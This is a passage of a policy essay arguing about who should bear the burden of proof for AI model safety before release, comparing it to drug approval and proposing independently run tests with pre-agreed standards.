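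Drug companies must show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it, while companies can sell most ordinary products until someone finds a problem. OpenAI's November proposal is closer to the rule for medicines, because developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that control over AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. A company that makes such a commitment voluntarily can later drop it, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

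There are good reasons to put most of the burden of proof on developers, who profit from the model, hold much of the evidence and can run tests before anyone else has access. But nobody can prove that a model will never cause harm, so demanding complete proof would amount to a ban. Developers would also be judging their own work. According to Bengio and colleagues, there is no established way to check a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before it releases a model. Small companies may be unable to afford a large trial unless several companies share the cost.

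A fairer arrangement would require critics to state a harm claim specifically enough to test, and the developer to pay for a test that someone independent runs or checks. Both sides would agree beforehand on what result was good enough, with a stricter standard for larger harms and irreversible releases. A developer that met the standard could release the model, and critics would then need new evidence, or a relevant change in the model or its users, to reopen the question.
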